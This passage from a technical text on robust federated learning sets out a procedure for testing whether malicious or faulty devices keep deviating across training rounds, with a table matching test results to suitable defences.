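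Tertulino and colleagues say that ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils as well as the blockchain does, at negligible cost, if the hospitals trust one operator to check them. The blockchain gives all hospitals a shared record of who took part. At the prices they assumed, a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

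### A procedure for testing persistence

An operator who can see individual messages can test whether a device's past deviation predicts its future deviation. The test requires a few hundred rounds of logs, ideally from a run with a robust aggregation rule.

**1. The server should log each message with its origin.** Each entry should contain the round, the device's serial number or credential, the data it used, its software version and any recent repair. Whole gradients take up too much space, so the server can instead store each gradient's inner products with 100 fixed random vectors. These products take 400 bytes per gradient, and the server can add them up over rounds like the gradients. The random vectors have to stay secret, or an attacker could choose errors that leave the products unchanged.

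**2. Measuring deviation within each round.** The server subtracts the round's median from every entry so that changes in the model are not mistaken for changes in a device. It should also log the largest deviation and any wrong answers to repeated tasks, because an average over many rounds can hide short bursts.

**3. Compare two blocks of rounds.** The operator averages each device's deviations over one block of rounds, does the same for a later block, and calculates the correlation between the two averages across devices. Suppose 20 of 100 devices add 0.5 to gradients that have a standard deviation of 1. If the same 20 attack throughout, the expected correlation is 0.8 with blocks of 100 rounds and 0.5 with blocks of 25. If the 20 are chosen at random each round, the expected correlation is about zero, and the measured value rarely falls outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

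**4. Increasing the gap between the blocks gives a rough upper limit for the defence's memory.** If the attackers change every 500 rounds, the correlation is high for blocks that are close together and disappears for those more than 500 rounds apart.

**5. A correlation near zero may only mean that the errors are too small to detect.** To check, the operator can add a known error to the logged values of a few devices, without changing the training run, and see whether the correlation rises.

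**6. Separating unusual devices from unusual data.** An honest device with rare data can resemble an attacker because it also deviates in the same direction every time. In a data centre, the operator can swap the data between devices and see whether the deviation moves with the data. If the data cannot move, the server can send several devices the same public batch and compare their results, though an attacker who recognises the batch may return an honest result.

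The table shows which defence each result suggests.

| Result | Suitable defence |
|---|---|
| The same devices deviate, even with other data | Long records or device momentum, and removal once a repeated task confirms the fault |
| Deviation lasts for some time and then moves to other devices | Momentum with a memory much shorter than that time, or DynaBRO if all devices have similar data |
| Past deviation predicts nothing, although the test detects planted errors | A memoryless robust rule with large batches, or shared tasks if the server can copy the data |
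| Deviation moves with the data | No bans; more similar data on each device where possible |
| One participant can easily obtain new names | Registration or costly names first, and until then a defence against chosen identities |
| The server sees only sums | Small groups if attackers are rare, or clipping on the device with a proof |

The logs only show how devices have behaved so far. Past behaviour is a reasonable guide to worn-out chips, which do not react to the server's defence, but a deliberate attacker might switch devices once the server starts banning them. Even if the test shows that identities have persisted, the operator should choose the threat model for such an attacker by asking how many devices the attacker could reach and how quickly it could move between them.
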